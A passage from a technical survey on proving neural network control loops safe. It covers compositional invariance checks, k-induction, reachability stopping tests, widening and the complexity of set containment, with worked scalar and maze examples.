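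Their algorithm builds such bridges automatically by pairing boxes of states with bounds on the network's output. It starts with the whole candidate and computes output bounds with AutoLiRPA, the core engine of α,β-CROWN. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether every combination of a state in the box and an output within the bounds leads into S. If so, this box is done. If every combination leads out of S, the candidate is not inductive and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it halves the box along each dimension and repeats the check on each piece, with new output bounds. It could go on splitting forever, but in the experiments it always finished.

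In these experiments, a controller steers a point through a two-dimensional maze. Each step adds a tenth of the network's two outputs to the two coordinates. The candidate, the same box for all controllers, is slightly smaller than the safe region. The table compares the algorithm with running Z3 on the whole loop at once, for six of the nine controllers, each with two layers:

| Neurons per layer | Z3 on the whole loop | Compositional method | Splits | Result |
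|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 12 | invariant |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | 8 | invariant |
| 64 | over an hour | 0.8 s | 15 | invariant |
| 128 | over an hour | 2.2 s | 64 | not invariant |
| 512 | over an hour | 3.0 s | 60 | invariant |
| 1,024 | over an hour | 1.9 s | 38 | invariant |

In a second version of the maze, an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 multiplies every move. The method proved that the candidate set is invariant for all nine retrained controllers, in at most 5.2 seconds.

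The speed-up is large, but it is measured against Z3 alone, which is a weak baseline. Zhou and Tripakis also tried to give the whole loop to network verifiers, but at the time these typically could not add a network's input to its output, which the maze requires. The computation graphs that Li and colleagues describe now allow this addition. Separate proofs are still useful for plants that such a graph cannot express, such as those with logical conditions. Both mazes have only two state variables, and the user must supply a candidate invariant.

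The loop with 128 neurons per layer failed the one-step check, but the reachability tool NNV proved it safe for 50 steps from its initial states. The one-step check proved the loops with 40 and 512 neurons per layer safe for unlimited time, but NNV could not prove them safe for 50 steps because its over-approximations spread beyond the safe region.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) applies the compositional approach in interactive theorem provers, where a person develops a proof and the software checks it.

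### Sets that the loop leaves and re-enters

Some sets fail the one-step check because trajectories leave them briefly and then return. Suppose F rotates the plane by 45° about the origin and scales all distances by 0.9, and let S be the square [−1, 1]². One step takes the corner (1, 1) to about (0, 1.27), which is outside S. Two steps rotate S by 90° and scale it by 0.81, which gives the square [−0.81, 0.81]², inside S.

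The union of S and F(S) is then invariant, since F maps S to F(S) and F(S) back into S. More generally, if k steps map S into itself, the union of S and its images after 1 to k − 1 steps is invariant. This union proves safety only if all these images are also safe. In the example, if the states above a height of 1.2 were unsafe, a trajectory from (1, 1) would reach one in its first step, although it returns to the square in its second.

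To detect the return, a tool usually has to analyse the k steps jointly. If it encloses the first image of the square in a box, it gets [−1.27, 1.27]², and the box around the next image is [−1.62, 1.62]². The boxes grow because of the wrapping effect, so the tool misses the return. A joint analysis contains k copies of the network, so it takes much more computation. Sometimes a different shape avoids the problem. A regular octagon centred on the origin passes the ordinary one-step check here because a 45° turn maps it onto itself.

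The interval [1.5, 1.9] fails the check for any number of steps, because the trajectory from 1.5 moves steadily towards 0 and never returns to the interval.

### k-induction

A related technique, k-induction, comes from the verification of hardware and software, as *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) recounts. To prove that no trajectory ever leaves S, it is enough to show two things:

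1. The first k states of every trajectory from an initial state lie in S.
2. Whenever k consecutive states of a trajectory lie in S, so does the next one.

For k = 1, this is the ordinary induction argument. A larger k makes condition 2 easier to meet, because the condition then has more assumptions, but adds steps to condition 1.

The rotating square meets condition 2 with k = 2. If the initial set is [−0.7, 0.7]², the square also meets condition 1, because the states after one step extend at most 0.9 in each direction. Trajectories from this initial set therefore stay in the square forever, although the square is not invariant. This proof works even if every state outside the square is unsafe, whereas a proof using the union also requires F(S) to be safe.

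Every proof by k-induction implies that an ordinary invariant set exists, consisting of the states in S from which the next k − 1 states also lie in S. In the example, this set is the square with its corners cut off. A one-step check of the right set could therefore, in principle, prove anything that k-induction proves. The advantage of k-induction is that S can be much simpler than this invariant set.

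*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) proves a theorem consistent with this. For every k, including k = 1, a system is safe if and only if it has a k-inductive barrier certificate. A barrier certificate is a function that is low on the initial states and high on the unsafe ones, and whose value cannot go from low to high along any trajectory. In the k-inductive version, k consecutive values below a threshold guarantee that the next value is below it too.

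For a badly chosen S, k-induction can fail for every k. This happens in the scalar example when S is the whole safe interval [−5, 5] and the initial states are in [1.5, 1.9]. For any k, some trajectory that starts above 2 stays in S for k steps and then passes 5, so condition 2 fails. The loop never reaches such a starting point from [1.5, 1.9], but condition 2 applies to all states in S. Ordinary induction succeeds with S = [−2, 2].

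### Multi-step proofs for trained controllers

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presented whiRL 2.0, an early tool for applying k-induction to trained networks. The tool alternates between two searches. The first looks for a violation within k steps of an initial state, which would disprove the property. The second looks for a violating sequence of k steps from any state, initial or not, and if none exists, the property holds. If neither search is conclusive, the tool increases k by 1.

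Amir and colleagues tested their method on several cases, including Aurora, a network with 48 hidden neurons that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. They proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. This is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, and they proved it by ruling out k consecutive decisions without an increase. The proof took a few seconds with k = 2. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor required k = 5 and about 4.5 hours.

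These times show that extra copies of the network add a lot of computing time, even for a network this small. The tool limited the search by using the overlap between consecutive inputs. Aurora's input is its last ten observations, and nine of them reappear at the next step. For Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, k = 1 was enough to prove a safety property in about 20 minutes, under assumptions about download times.

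One can train the controller so that the proof succeeds with a small k, instead of increasing k until it does. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* for a spacecraft that has to dock with another. They wanted to prove that after k steps either its distance from the target or its speed has fallen by some minimum amount. Speed cannot fall forever, so the spacecraft must eventually start moving closer.

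The original controller had two layers of 256 neurons. In many regions it violated the property for every k they tried, because the spacecraft moved away from the target for many steps before turning round. They cut the layers to 20 neurons, replaced tanh with ReLU, and rewarded the network for reducing the distance measure used in the proof. The new controller flew the spacecraft almost straight to the target. They then divided the state space into 71 regions and proved the property in every one, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. The proof took 72 minutes for the slowest region, but less than two seconds for half of them.

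Mandal and colleagues note that this does not prove that the spacecraft ever docks. It also does not prove that the spacecraft keeps to the speed limit, which is the safety requirement. The argument also requires the trajectory to stay where the property holds, because it applies the property repeatedly along the trajectory. Mandal and colleagues checked positions up to 25 metres from the target in each direction and speeds up to 0.2 metres per second, and showing that the spacecraft stays within those limits would take a separate invariance proof. Their most complete results for this problem came from a different method, which trains a certificate together with the controller and proves both docking and safety.

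Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use neural networks as barrier certificates. A conventional barrier certificate B must never increase along a trajectory. In this version, B may rise by up to ε in one step, but after k steps it must be no higher than at the start. B is at most 0 on the initial states and above (k − 1)ε on the unsafe ones, so k − 1 rises in a row cannot bring a trajectory to an unsafe state. As with the rotating square, a trajectory may leave the set where B ≤ 0, but it is back after k steps.

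They found certificates with k = 2 or 3 for three systems with two state variables each. One certificate was a network with only four hidden neurons, which passed after one round of retraining on counterexamples. All three certificates fail the conventional conditions with k = 1. By the theorem in Alavi and colleagues, every safe system also has a conventional certificate, so these systems don't need k-induction, though a conventional certificate may be harder to find. None of the three systems has a neural controller, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on neural feedback loops.

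## Stopping forward reachability when new sets are contained in old ones

The one-step check needs a candidate set, which so far someone had to supply, but forward reachability can build one from the initial states. The tool computes over-approximations step by step, as it would for a finite horizon. After each step, it compares the newest set with all the earlier ones. If the earlier sets together already contain every state in the newest one, they form an invariant set, and the tool can stop with a proof that holds for all time.

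### The stopping test and its proof

Let X(0) be the set of initial states, and suppose it contains no unsafe state. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the tool does the following:

1. It computes X(k) = post(X(k − 1)).
2. If X(k) contains an unsafe state, it stops without an answer.
3. If X(k) lies in the union U = X(0) ∪ … ∪ X(k − 1), it stops with a proof that the loop is safe forever.

Any state x in U lies in some X(j) with j ≤ k − 1, and F(x) lies in X(j + 1) because post over-approximates. If j < k − 1, then X(j + 1) is one of the sets that make up U. If j = k − 1, then X(j + 1) is X(k), which lies in U because the test succeeded. The loop therefore maps U into itself. U also contains the initial states and no unsafe ones, so it meets all three conditions for a safety proof.

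The argument uses only one property of post, that X(j + 1) contains every successor of X(j). The bounds may be loose, and they may even be looser on a smaller set. Suppose bound propagation gives a ReLU's lower line slope 1 if the neuron's input reaches further above 0 than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. In the scalar example, this rule gives an upper bound on the next state of −0.05 for the interval [−1.8, −0.1], but 0.55 for the smaller interval [−1.8, −0.3]. With such bounds, applying post once more after the test has succeeded may give a set that is not contained in U, although the loop cannot leave U.

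Rechecking the result by computing post(U) is more demanding, because the tool has to apply post to each X(j) separately and take the union of the results. One convex set around all of U may include states that the loop maps out of U. If the tool cuts U into different pieces, such as small cells that each lie inside some X(j), its bounds should also be monotone, meaning that the result for a subset always lies inside the result for the set that contains it.

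Many reachability tools omit the stopping test. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, include the horizon T in their definition of the verification problem and allow a different set of unsafe states at each step. An all-time proof of the kind above needs the same set of unsafe states at every step, because U contains no information about when the loop visits a state.

### Unions of template polyhedra

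In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) applied the stopping test to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They call their method the first to prove neural controllers safe for unbounded time. Karg and Lucia had already certified an invariant polygon for a neural controller in 2020, but they took the polygon from another controller, while Bacci and colleagues build their invariant set from the initial states.

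Their networks choose among a few actions, such as braking and accelerating. A network has one output per action, and the controller takes the action with the highest output. The tool stores the reachable states as a union of template polyhedra. For each polyhedron P in the union, each action a and each direction δ in the template, it solves a MILP:

maximize δ·x⁺
subject to x ∈ P,
no other action has a higher output than a at x,
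x⁺ = f(x, a) + c, for some disturbance c within its bounds.

The maximum is the offset of a new polyhedron in direction δ. If the network never chooses a in P, the program has no solution and the tool adds no polyhedron. For a plant that switches between several laws of motion, such as a ball that bounces when it hits the ground, the tool solves a separate set of programs for each law.

Splitting by action avoids enclosing the states after braking and the states after accelerating in a single convex set, which would also contain everything in between. But with two actions, each polyhedron can produce two new ones at every step, so there could be 2ᵏ after k steps. The method is practical only because many of them are redundant.

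The tool encodes nonlinear terms in the program as a lookup table. It divides the range of the variables in these terms into small intervals and uses interval arithmetic to bound the result on each. For sin θ with θ between 0 and 0.2, a table with two rows would pair [0, 0.1] with [0, 0.0999] and [0.1, 0.2] with [0.0998, 0.1987]. Binary variables select exactly one row. The tool splits the input intervals until the output intervals are narrow enough, so greater precision requires more binary variables.

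The table needs a bounded range, which the template has to provide. In the cart-pole test problem, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The nonlinear terms involve only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so the template bounds these two and leaves the cart's position and speed free. But the network also takes the cart's position and speed as inputs, so the inputs to its neurons can be arbitrarily large, and no finite M is large enough for the big-M encoding. As printed, the program excludes states that are too far out for M, and the proof doesn't show that the cart avoids them.

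### How the template decides the outcome in cruise control

In another test problem, a network controls a car that follows a lead car driving at a constant 28 metres per second. Every tenth of a second, the network either accelerates or brakes the following car at 1 metre per second squared. A state is unsafe if the following car has reached or passed the lead car. Bacci and colleagues analysed one network using three templates, with the cars starting 20 to 40 metres apart.

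With boxes, the computed sets included a crash, because a box bounds each car's position separately and does not preserve the distance between them. Suppose the lead car is between 100 and 120 metres along the road and the other car is exactly 10 metres behind it, so between 90 and 110. The smallest box around these states also contains the state with the lead car at 100 metres and the follower at 110, which counts as a crash.

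Octagons also bound sums and differences of pairs of variables, including the distance between the cars, and they contained no crash states. But the analysis never ended, because the lead car moves 2.8 metres forward at every step and each new octagon contained positions further along the road than any before it. More precise bounds could not have helped. The lead car eventually leaves every bounded set, so any invariant set for this model has to be unbounded.

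The third template has eight directions, which give upper and lower bounds on the distance between the cars, the difference in their speeds, the lead car's speed and the following car's acceleration. It leaves out position along the road, which the analysis doesn't need because the next distance depends only on the current distance and the speed difference, and the network's only inputs are the distance and the following car's speed. With this template, the new sets were contained in old ones, and the proof succeeded. These polyhedra are boxes in the four new quantities, so boxes would have been enough in a model that used those quantities as its state.

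In the benchmark runs, which started from slightly different distances, the template led to new sets being contained in old ones for 20 of 22 controllers when the sensors had no noise. The successful runs took 467 steps on average, about 47 seconds of driving, and ended with 610 polyhedra. For a bouncing ball that the controller must keep in motion, ordinary boxes and octagons both worked, taking 237 and 203 steps on average.

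Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler method. It first analyses the network alone to compute a range of observations for which each action is possible, then analyses the plant with these ranges in place of the network. The method failed for every controller, either because the sets reached unsafe states or because the analysis ran out of time.

### Safe loops on which the test never succeeds

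The stopping test can fail forever on a safe loop, even with exact reachable sets. In the scalar example, the initial interval [1.5, 1.9] leads to

[1.25, 1.85], [0.875, 1.775], [0.4375, 1.6625], [0.21875, 1.49375], …

From the third step on, the lower end halves at every step. It approaches 0 without reaching it, so every interval contains states that no earlier interval did. The same can happen whenever a controller steers the plant towards a resting point outside the initial set, as many controllers are designed to do.

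Looser bounds do not solve the problem by themselves. If post widens every interval by 0.01 at both ends, the lower end approaches −0.02 instead of 0, again without reaching it. Rounding can solve it. For example, if the tool rounds both ends outwards to multiples of 0.01, the lower end becomes exactly 0 at the ninth step and the test succeeds at the tenth. The safe states contain only finitely many such intervals, so the sets cannot keep growing within them. But if the spacing is 0.75, rounding pushes the upper end past 2 at the first step, and the following intervals grow until they contain unsafe states. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also uses a finite description, a graph of cells, and treats the reachable set as converged once forward reachability has found an invariant set.

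A quicker remedy is to guess where the sequence is heading. Here the guess could be [0, 1.9], the invariant interval from the previous section, which contains all the sets above. Widening automates such guesses. It comes from abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing programs with sets of values instead of single ones. Cousot and Cousot (1992) define a widening operator ∇ by two requirements. The set A ∇ B must contain both A and B, and repeated widening must stop producing larger sets after finitely many steps. Starting from Y(0) = X(0), the tool checks whether post(Y(k)) ⊆ Y(k). If not, it continues with

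Y(k + 1) = Y(k) ∇ post(Y(k)).

*A minimalistic look at widening operators* (2009) describes the widened set as a conjecture about the limit, which the analysis then checks. That check is the ordinary one-step test, so a wrong conjecture cannot lead to a false proof.

The oldest widening for intervals drops any bound that has moved. A gentler version, widening with thresholds, moves the bound to the next value on a list chosen in advance. From [1.5, 1.9], the first step lowers the left end to 1.25 and leaves the right end within its bound, so only the left end needs widening:

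| New left end | Widened interval | After one step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−∞, 1.9] | (−∞, 1.85] | Invariant, but contains unsafe states |
| −5, the safety limit | [−5, 1.9] | [−6.5, 1.85] | Not invariant |
| −1, where the network has a kink | [−1, 1.9] | [−0.5, 1.85] | Proof |
| 0, the resting point | [0, 1.9] | [0, 1.85] | Proof |

Any left end from −2 to 0 works here, so the guess doesn't have to be exact. The thresholds −5, −1, 1 and 5 come straight from the safety limits and the kinks of the network. With these thresholds, the tool first tries [1, 1.9]. The next step lowers the left end to 0.5, so the tool moves it down to the threshold −1, and the proof succeeds.

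Widening guarantees that the analysis ends, but not that it ends with a safe set. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same trade-off for networks whose output is the result of an unbounded loop. Plain iteration typically does not terminate on these networks, so widening is often needed to make it stop, which loses some precision. Rounding to a fixed grid also guarantees that the analysis ends, but Cousot and Cousot prove that infinite families of sets with widening are more powerful in general than finite families. In the example, thresholds chosen from the problem gave a proof in two guesses, while the fine grid took ten steps and the coarse one failed.

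### What the containment test costs

Checking whether the newest set lies in the earlier ones can be trivial or extremely hard, depending on the shape of the sets and how the tool represents them. For two boxes in n dimensions, it takes 2n comparisons. For template polyhedra with the same directions, it is also enough to compare their offsets, provided that every hyperplane defining the inner polyhedron touches it.

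For general polytopes, let the inner one be {x : Ax ≤ a} and the outer one {x : Cx ≤ c}. A tool can maximize each Cᵢ·x over the inner polytope, which takes one linear program per facet of the outer one. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, give an equivalent test with a single larger program, which looks for a matrix Λ with non-negative entries such that

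ΛA = C and Λa ≤ c.

Each row of Λ shows how to derive one outer inequality by adding up inner ones. This form is often slower, but it can be part of a larger optimization problem, such as one that also chooses c.

A polytope can also be given by its corners, and this choice can greatly change how hard containment is to check. Freund and Orlin's *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems* shows that the problem is co-NP-complete when the inner polytope is given by inequalities and the outer one by corners. A single point of the inner polytope that lies outside the outer one disproves containment, but no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. According to *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026), the problem remains co-NP-complete even when the inner polytope is a cube. The other three combinations of inequalities and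 corners can be checked in polynomial time.

The stopping test checks whether X(k) is contained in a union of sets, which is also hard. Srivastava (1993), in *Subsumption and indexing in constraint query languages with linear arithmetic constraints*, proved that deciding whether a polyhedron lies in a finite union of polyhedra is co-NP-complete. The proof represents each true-or-false variable as a coordinate that is negative when the variable is true and nonnegative when it is false. A formula that lists alternatives, each a combination of up to three conditions, becomes a union of regions, one per alternative. A large cube around the origin lies in this union exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. All the regions have sides parallel to the axes, so the problem is hard even for boxes.

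Comparing X(k) with each earlier set separately, instead of with their union, is also sound, but it can fail to detect that the computation can stop. Srivastava, working on databases whose entries are sets of numbers, gives an example that starts with the intervals [0, 5] and [5, 10]. A rule averages a number from each interval, which gives [2.5, 7.5]. This lies in the union of the two intervals but in neither of them. The union test stops the computation at once, but with separate comparisons it would never stop, because the rule keeps producing new intervals of length 5, and none of them lies inside another.

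An exact test can subtract the earlier sets from X(k) one at a time. Removing one polyhedron leaves at most one piece per facet, and the tool then compares each piece with the remaining polyhedra. The number of pieces can grow exponentially. Srivastava notes that this method can be very slow when X(k) is contained in the earlier sets, which is the result needed for a safety proof. For boxes, the tool can instead cut the space along all their sides and check every cell. With 610 boxes, there are at most about 1.5 million cells in two dimensions, but about 3 × 10¹⁸ in six. Before the final step, X(k) is never contained in the earlier sets, and random sampling may quickly find a state outside them, so it makes sense to sample first and run the exact test only when sampling finds no such state.

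Many reachability tools use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre z and generators g₁, …, gₘ, and consists of all points

z + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with every βⱼ between −1 and 1.

Applying a linear map to a zonotope only requires transforming its centre and generators, so long computations take little compute. Checking that a zonotope lies in a polytope given by inequalities is also easy, because the largest value of Cᵢ·x on the zonotope is Cᵢ·z + |Cᵢ·g₁| + … + |Cᵢ·gₘ|.

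Checking whether one zonotope contains another is much harder. In *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, Kulmburg and Althoff name the verification of invariant sets as a use for this test. They prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, even when the inner zonotope is a cube, but can be solved in polynomial time if the dimension is fixed. One method is to convert the outer zonotope to inequalities, one for each facet. With 60 generators, it has at most 120 facets in two dimensions and up to 11 million in six.

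For larger problems, Sadraddini and Tedrake give a linear program that can prove containment but may fail to detect it. The program searches for a way to write the generators of the inner zonotope, and the shift between the two centres, as combinations of the outer generators. If the absolute weights on each outer generator add up to at most 1, the inner zonotope lies in the outer one. In their examples, the test was rarely much too strict. *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, by Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, adds two random methods and a search through the corners. A random method can disprove containment by finding a point outside, but it cannot prove containment because it confirms it only with a certain probability.

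Containment is hard to decide even approximately. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) shows that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the answer to any desired accuracy in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and the accuracy. This holds even when the outer zonotope has fewer than two generators per dimension. In *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) give a fast randomized algorithm for a zonotope in d dimensions and any convex outer set that can be queried point by point. It either finds a point of the zonotope outside the outer set or reports that the zonotope fits after the outer set is enlarged by a factor of order √(d/log d). They also prove that no algorithm with a polynomial number of queries can achieve a better order. To show that the original zonotope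 fits, one would have to enlarge it by this factor before the test, so the method would recognise an invariant set only if the loop shrinks it considerably in one step. Even then, a report that the zonotope fits has a small chance of being wrong.

### Temporal specifications and networks with memory

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) use the stopping test for more general requirements, written in linear temporal logic. Besides "always", this logic can express that something eventually happens, or that one condition holds until another does. Their controllers are recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. This memory is part of the system's state, so an invariant set has to bound it along with the plant's state. They prove that verification is decidable for requirements about a fixed number of steps and undecidable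 in general.

Checking finitely many steps can refute an "always" requirement or prove an "eventually" one. To prove "always", Hosseini and colleagues search for an invariant set in two ways at once. The first applies the stopping test to sets computed from the initial states. If the sets are exact, it finds the smallest invariant set that contains the initial states. The second starts from the entire state space and computes where the system can be after each step. If every state in the set for step k meets the requirement, so does every trajectory from step k onward, and only the earlier steps from the initial states remain to be checked. The second search works for systems whose state soon depends little on where they started. It never works in the scalar example, because F maps the real line onto itself and the sets do not shrink.

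An invariant set can also disprove the claim that a system eventually reaches its goal, if the goal is false everywhere in the set. Otherwise the method searches for a lasso, a path that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. Such a path repeats forever if the system has no random or unknown inputs, and can repeat forever if it has unknown inputs.

The published lasso test can report a lasso that doesn't exist. It computes the set P(t) of states that some path can reach after t steps without meeting the goal, and reports a lasso if P(t) overlaps an earlier set. But different paths may have reached the shared state at the two times. In the scalar example, let the initial states be [1.5, 1.9] and the goal x ≤ 1. Then P(0) = [1.5, 1.9] and P(1) = [1.25, 1.85] overlap, so the test reports that some path never reaches the goal, although every path reaches it within six steps.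 A correct test has to find a single path that visits the same state at two different times. A MILP that contains all the steps can express this with an extra equation.

The experiments on "always" requirements use the cart-pole again. The pole must stay within a given angle and the cart within 1 metre of the centre. Hosseini and colleagues report proofs for a network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, at all four angle limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each. Three of these proofs came from the first step of the search that starts with the entire state space, where the algorithm checks whether every state meets the requirement. Some states cannot meet it, because the state space includes cart positions up to 4.8 metres from the centre.

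The results for a network with one layer of 32 neurons are also inconsistent. The stopping test succeeded at the third step for the strictest angle limit, which proves that the three looser limits hold too. Yet the runs for two of the looser limits timed out, and the run for the third ended at the eighth step without finding an invariant set. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that the method works on this problem, though the stopping test itself is sound.

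The two tools also differ in how many steps they can search. Hosseini and colleagues first try bound propagation. If that is inconclusive, they put all the steps into one MILP, which avoids the wrapping effect but grows with every step. On a simulated moon landing, checking the lander's angle took 33 to 39 seconds for the fourth step and 396 to 553 seconds for the tenth, and their search for invariant sets on the cart-pole stopped at nine steps. Bacci and colleagues start each step from the polyhedra of the previous one, so each program covers only one step. Their analysis can run for hundreds of steps, as the cruise control problem required, but it depends on a template that keeps the accumulated error small.

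## Choosing the shape of the set and resizing it until it is invariant

In forward reachability, the loop determines the size of the set, and on some safe loops the sets never stop changing. A tool can instead choose a shape for the candidate set first, then look for a size at which one step maps the set into itself. Each attempt requires only a one-step check, so the tool can make many attempts. Some shapes fail at every size, and the tool must then try a different shape.

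### Treating the offsets as unknowns

Fix the template directions C₁, …, Cₘ and let the vector d hold the offsets. Each d gives a polytope S(d) = {x : Cx ≤ d}. The tightest template polyhedron around the states that the loop reaches from S(d) in one step has the offsets

Gᵢ(d) = max { Cᵢ·F(x) : x ∈ S(d) }.

S(d) is invariant exactly when G(d) ≤ d in every entry. A proof can also use upper bounds on the maxima, such as those Li and colleagues compute for each coordinate of the next state.

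One solution of G(d) ≤ d leads to many others. Lowering the offsets shrinks the set, so it cannot raise any entry of G. If G(d) ≤ d, then G(G(d)) ≤ G(d), so the polytope with offsets G(d) is also invariant, and the step can be repeated. In the scalar example with S = [−c, c], G(c) is 0.5c up to c = 1 and 1.5c − 1 above that. Starting from c = 1.8, this gives nested invariant intervals with c = 1.7, 1.55, 1.325 and so on. Harapanahalli and colleagues obtain such a family of boxes in continuous time, and they also run the computation backwards to get larger ones. In the scalar example, running it backwards from c = 1.8 gives 1.87, then 1.91, with c approaching 2.

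The hard part is finding the first solution. G(d) ≤ d is difficult to impose as constraints in a single optimization problem because each Gᵢ(d) is itself a maximum over a set that depends on d. *On Universal Minkowski Classes of Polytopes* (2026) explains why this is hard even for linear plants when the input is still to be chosen. The invariance conditions apply at the polytope's corners, and as the offsets change, the corners move and different facets meet at them, so the problem is generally non-convex. The paper fixes in advance which facets meet at which corner, so that the offsets and the corners depend linearly on the same parameters. This would not be enough for a neural feedback loop, where the state that moves furthest out may lie at a kink of the network instead of a corner of the polytope.

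### Shrinking, bisection and disturbances

Suppose a tool starts with c = 2.5 in the scalar example. The check fails because G(2.5) = 2.75. Replacing each offset with the smaller of its old and new values doesn't help, however often the tool repeats it, because the smaller of 2.5 and 2.75 is still 2.5. This step can lower an offset only where the image stops short of the facet, but the check fails where the image extends past the facet.

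The loop maps the states above 2.33 out of the interval, so they must be removed. Keeping only the states in the interval's image removes none of them, because they are images of other states in the interval. Repeatedly replacing c with G(c) is worse, because the interval grows to 2.75, 3.13, 3.69, 4.53 and 5.80, which is past the safety limit.

Bisection uses only the result of the check. It keeps the shape fixed and searches for a scale between 0 and 2.5, testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time. If the midpoint passes, the search continues above it, and otherwise below it. The table shows the first four tests, along with results for two versions of the loop in which a disturbance pushes the state by up to 0.25 or 0.4 at every step.

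| Test | No disturbance | Disturbance up to 0.25 | Disturbance up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 passes | 1.25 passes | 1.25 fails |
| 2 | 1.875 passes | 1.875 fails | 0.625 fails |
| 3 | 2.1875 fails | 1.5625 fails | 0.3125 fails |
| 4 | 2.03125 fails | 1.40625 passes | 0.15625 fails |
| Limit of the search | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sizes that would pass | up to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Without disturbances, the search converges to size 2, which gives the largest invariant interval. After ten tests, the largest size that passed and the smallest that failed differ by about 0.002. The limit also depends on the tool. With the lower line of slope 1/c from the section on failed checks, the search converges to √2, and with separate interval bounds for the plant and the network, no size passes.

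Disturbances impose a minimum size on the set. Near 0, the loop halves the state and the disturbance then adds up to 0.25, so the check requires 0.5c + 0.25 ≤ c, or c ≥ 0.5. Above c = 1, it requires 1.5c − 0.75 ≤ c, or c ≤ 1.5. A tool that keeps shrinking a failed candidate can therefore miss every valid size, as in the last column, where the search jumps from 1.25 to 0.625 and never returns to the valid range.

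Growing the set from below avoids this problem. With disturbances of up to 0.4, starting at c = 0 and repeatedly replacing c with G(c) gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on. The sequence approaches 0.8 without reaching it, so the tool has to stop iterating and try a slightly larger interval. At c = 0.82, the next state is at most 0.81, so the check passes. Bisection between 0.82 and 2.5 then finds the upper limit of 1.2.

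*A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (Trodden, 2015) studies this upward iteration for stable linear loops with bounded disturbances. If the template admits an invariant set, the iteration converges to the smallest one. The paper also shows that in a linear loop only one vector of offsets satisfies G(d) = d, and that a single linear program can find it. The program maximizes the offsets that one step can still reproduce. It is unbounded if the chosen directions admit no invariant set, so solving it also shows whether one exists.

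The upward iteration still works with a neural network if the tool computes exact maxima, because the iteration requires only that a larger set never has a smaller image. The shortcut with a single program does not carry over, because its proof relies on a property of linear maps, that doubling a set doubles its image. This property fails when a network reaches its maximum output. With disturbances of up to 0.25, the scalar example has two solutions of G(c) = c, at 0.5 and 1.5. Above 1.5 the image is always larger than the interval, so a search for the largest reproducible size would never end.

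### Moving single facets

Scaling changes all the offsets in proportion, which is often too rigid. Suppose that a loop with two state variables follows

x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.5y,  y⁺ = 0.5y.

One step from the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 can reach x = 1.4, so the square is not invariant. Because the loop is linear, squares of every other size fail too. But a box |x| ≤ a, |y| ≤ b is invariant whenever 0.9a + 0.5b ≤ a, which means a ≥ 5b. The tool can therefore move the left and right sides out to x = ±5, or the top and bottom in to y = ±0.2.

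When one facet fails the check, moving a different facet can fix it. Here the right-hand facet fails, and lowering the top facet fixes the failure because large values of y push x outwards.

Ben Sassi and Girard (2010), in *Computation of Polytopic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems using Linear Programming*, automate the choice for plants in continuous time whose equations are polynomials. Each round of their method has two stages:

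1. For each facet, a linear program computes a guaranteed lower bound on how fast the motion points inward. If no bound is negative, the motion never points outward and the polytope is invariant.
2. Otherwise, another linear program moves all the facets by up to a small distance ε, in the way that most improves the worst bound.

The second stage uses multipliers that come from solving the linear programs in the first. These multipliers give a guaranteed limit on how far each bound can fall when a facet moves by a given distance. If the limits show that every bound will be non-negative after the move, the new polytope is proved invariant without a further check.

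Ben Sassi and Girard tried the method on a model of a nerve cell's electrical activity, whose two variables settle into a repeating cycle. Using eight evenly spaced directions, the method found an invariant octagon around the cycle after 15 rounds. For a three-variable model of plankton growth, it found an invariant set with 18 facets after 11 rounds. Each computation took a few seconds.

The search can also take the initial and unsafe states into account. In *Controller Synthesis for Robust Invariance of Polynomial Dynamical Systems using Linear Programming* (2011), Ben Sassi and Girard keep every offset between two limits, set by a polytope of initial states and a polytope of safe states. Any invariant set they find then meets all three conditions for a safety proof. In the example with two variables, suppose the initial states satisfy |x| ≤ 0.5 and |y| ≤ 0.3, and safety requires |x| ≤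 2. Then b must be at least 0.3 and a at most 2, and every a from 1.5 to 2 works with b = 0.3. The 2011 method also allows for disturbances and adjusts the controller between moves, which is impossible when the network is fixed.

For a neural feedback loop, a MILP can compute the exact maximum for each facet, but it does not provide multipliers that bound the effect of moving a facet. A tool would therefore have to guess which facet to move and then repeat the check.

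### Learning from counterexamples

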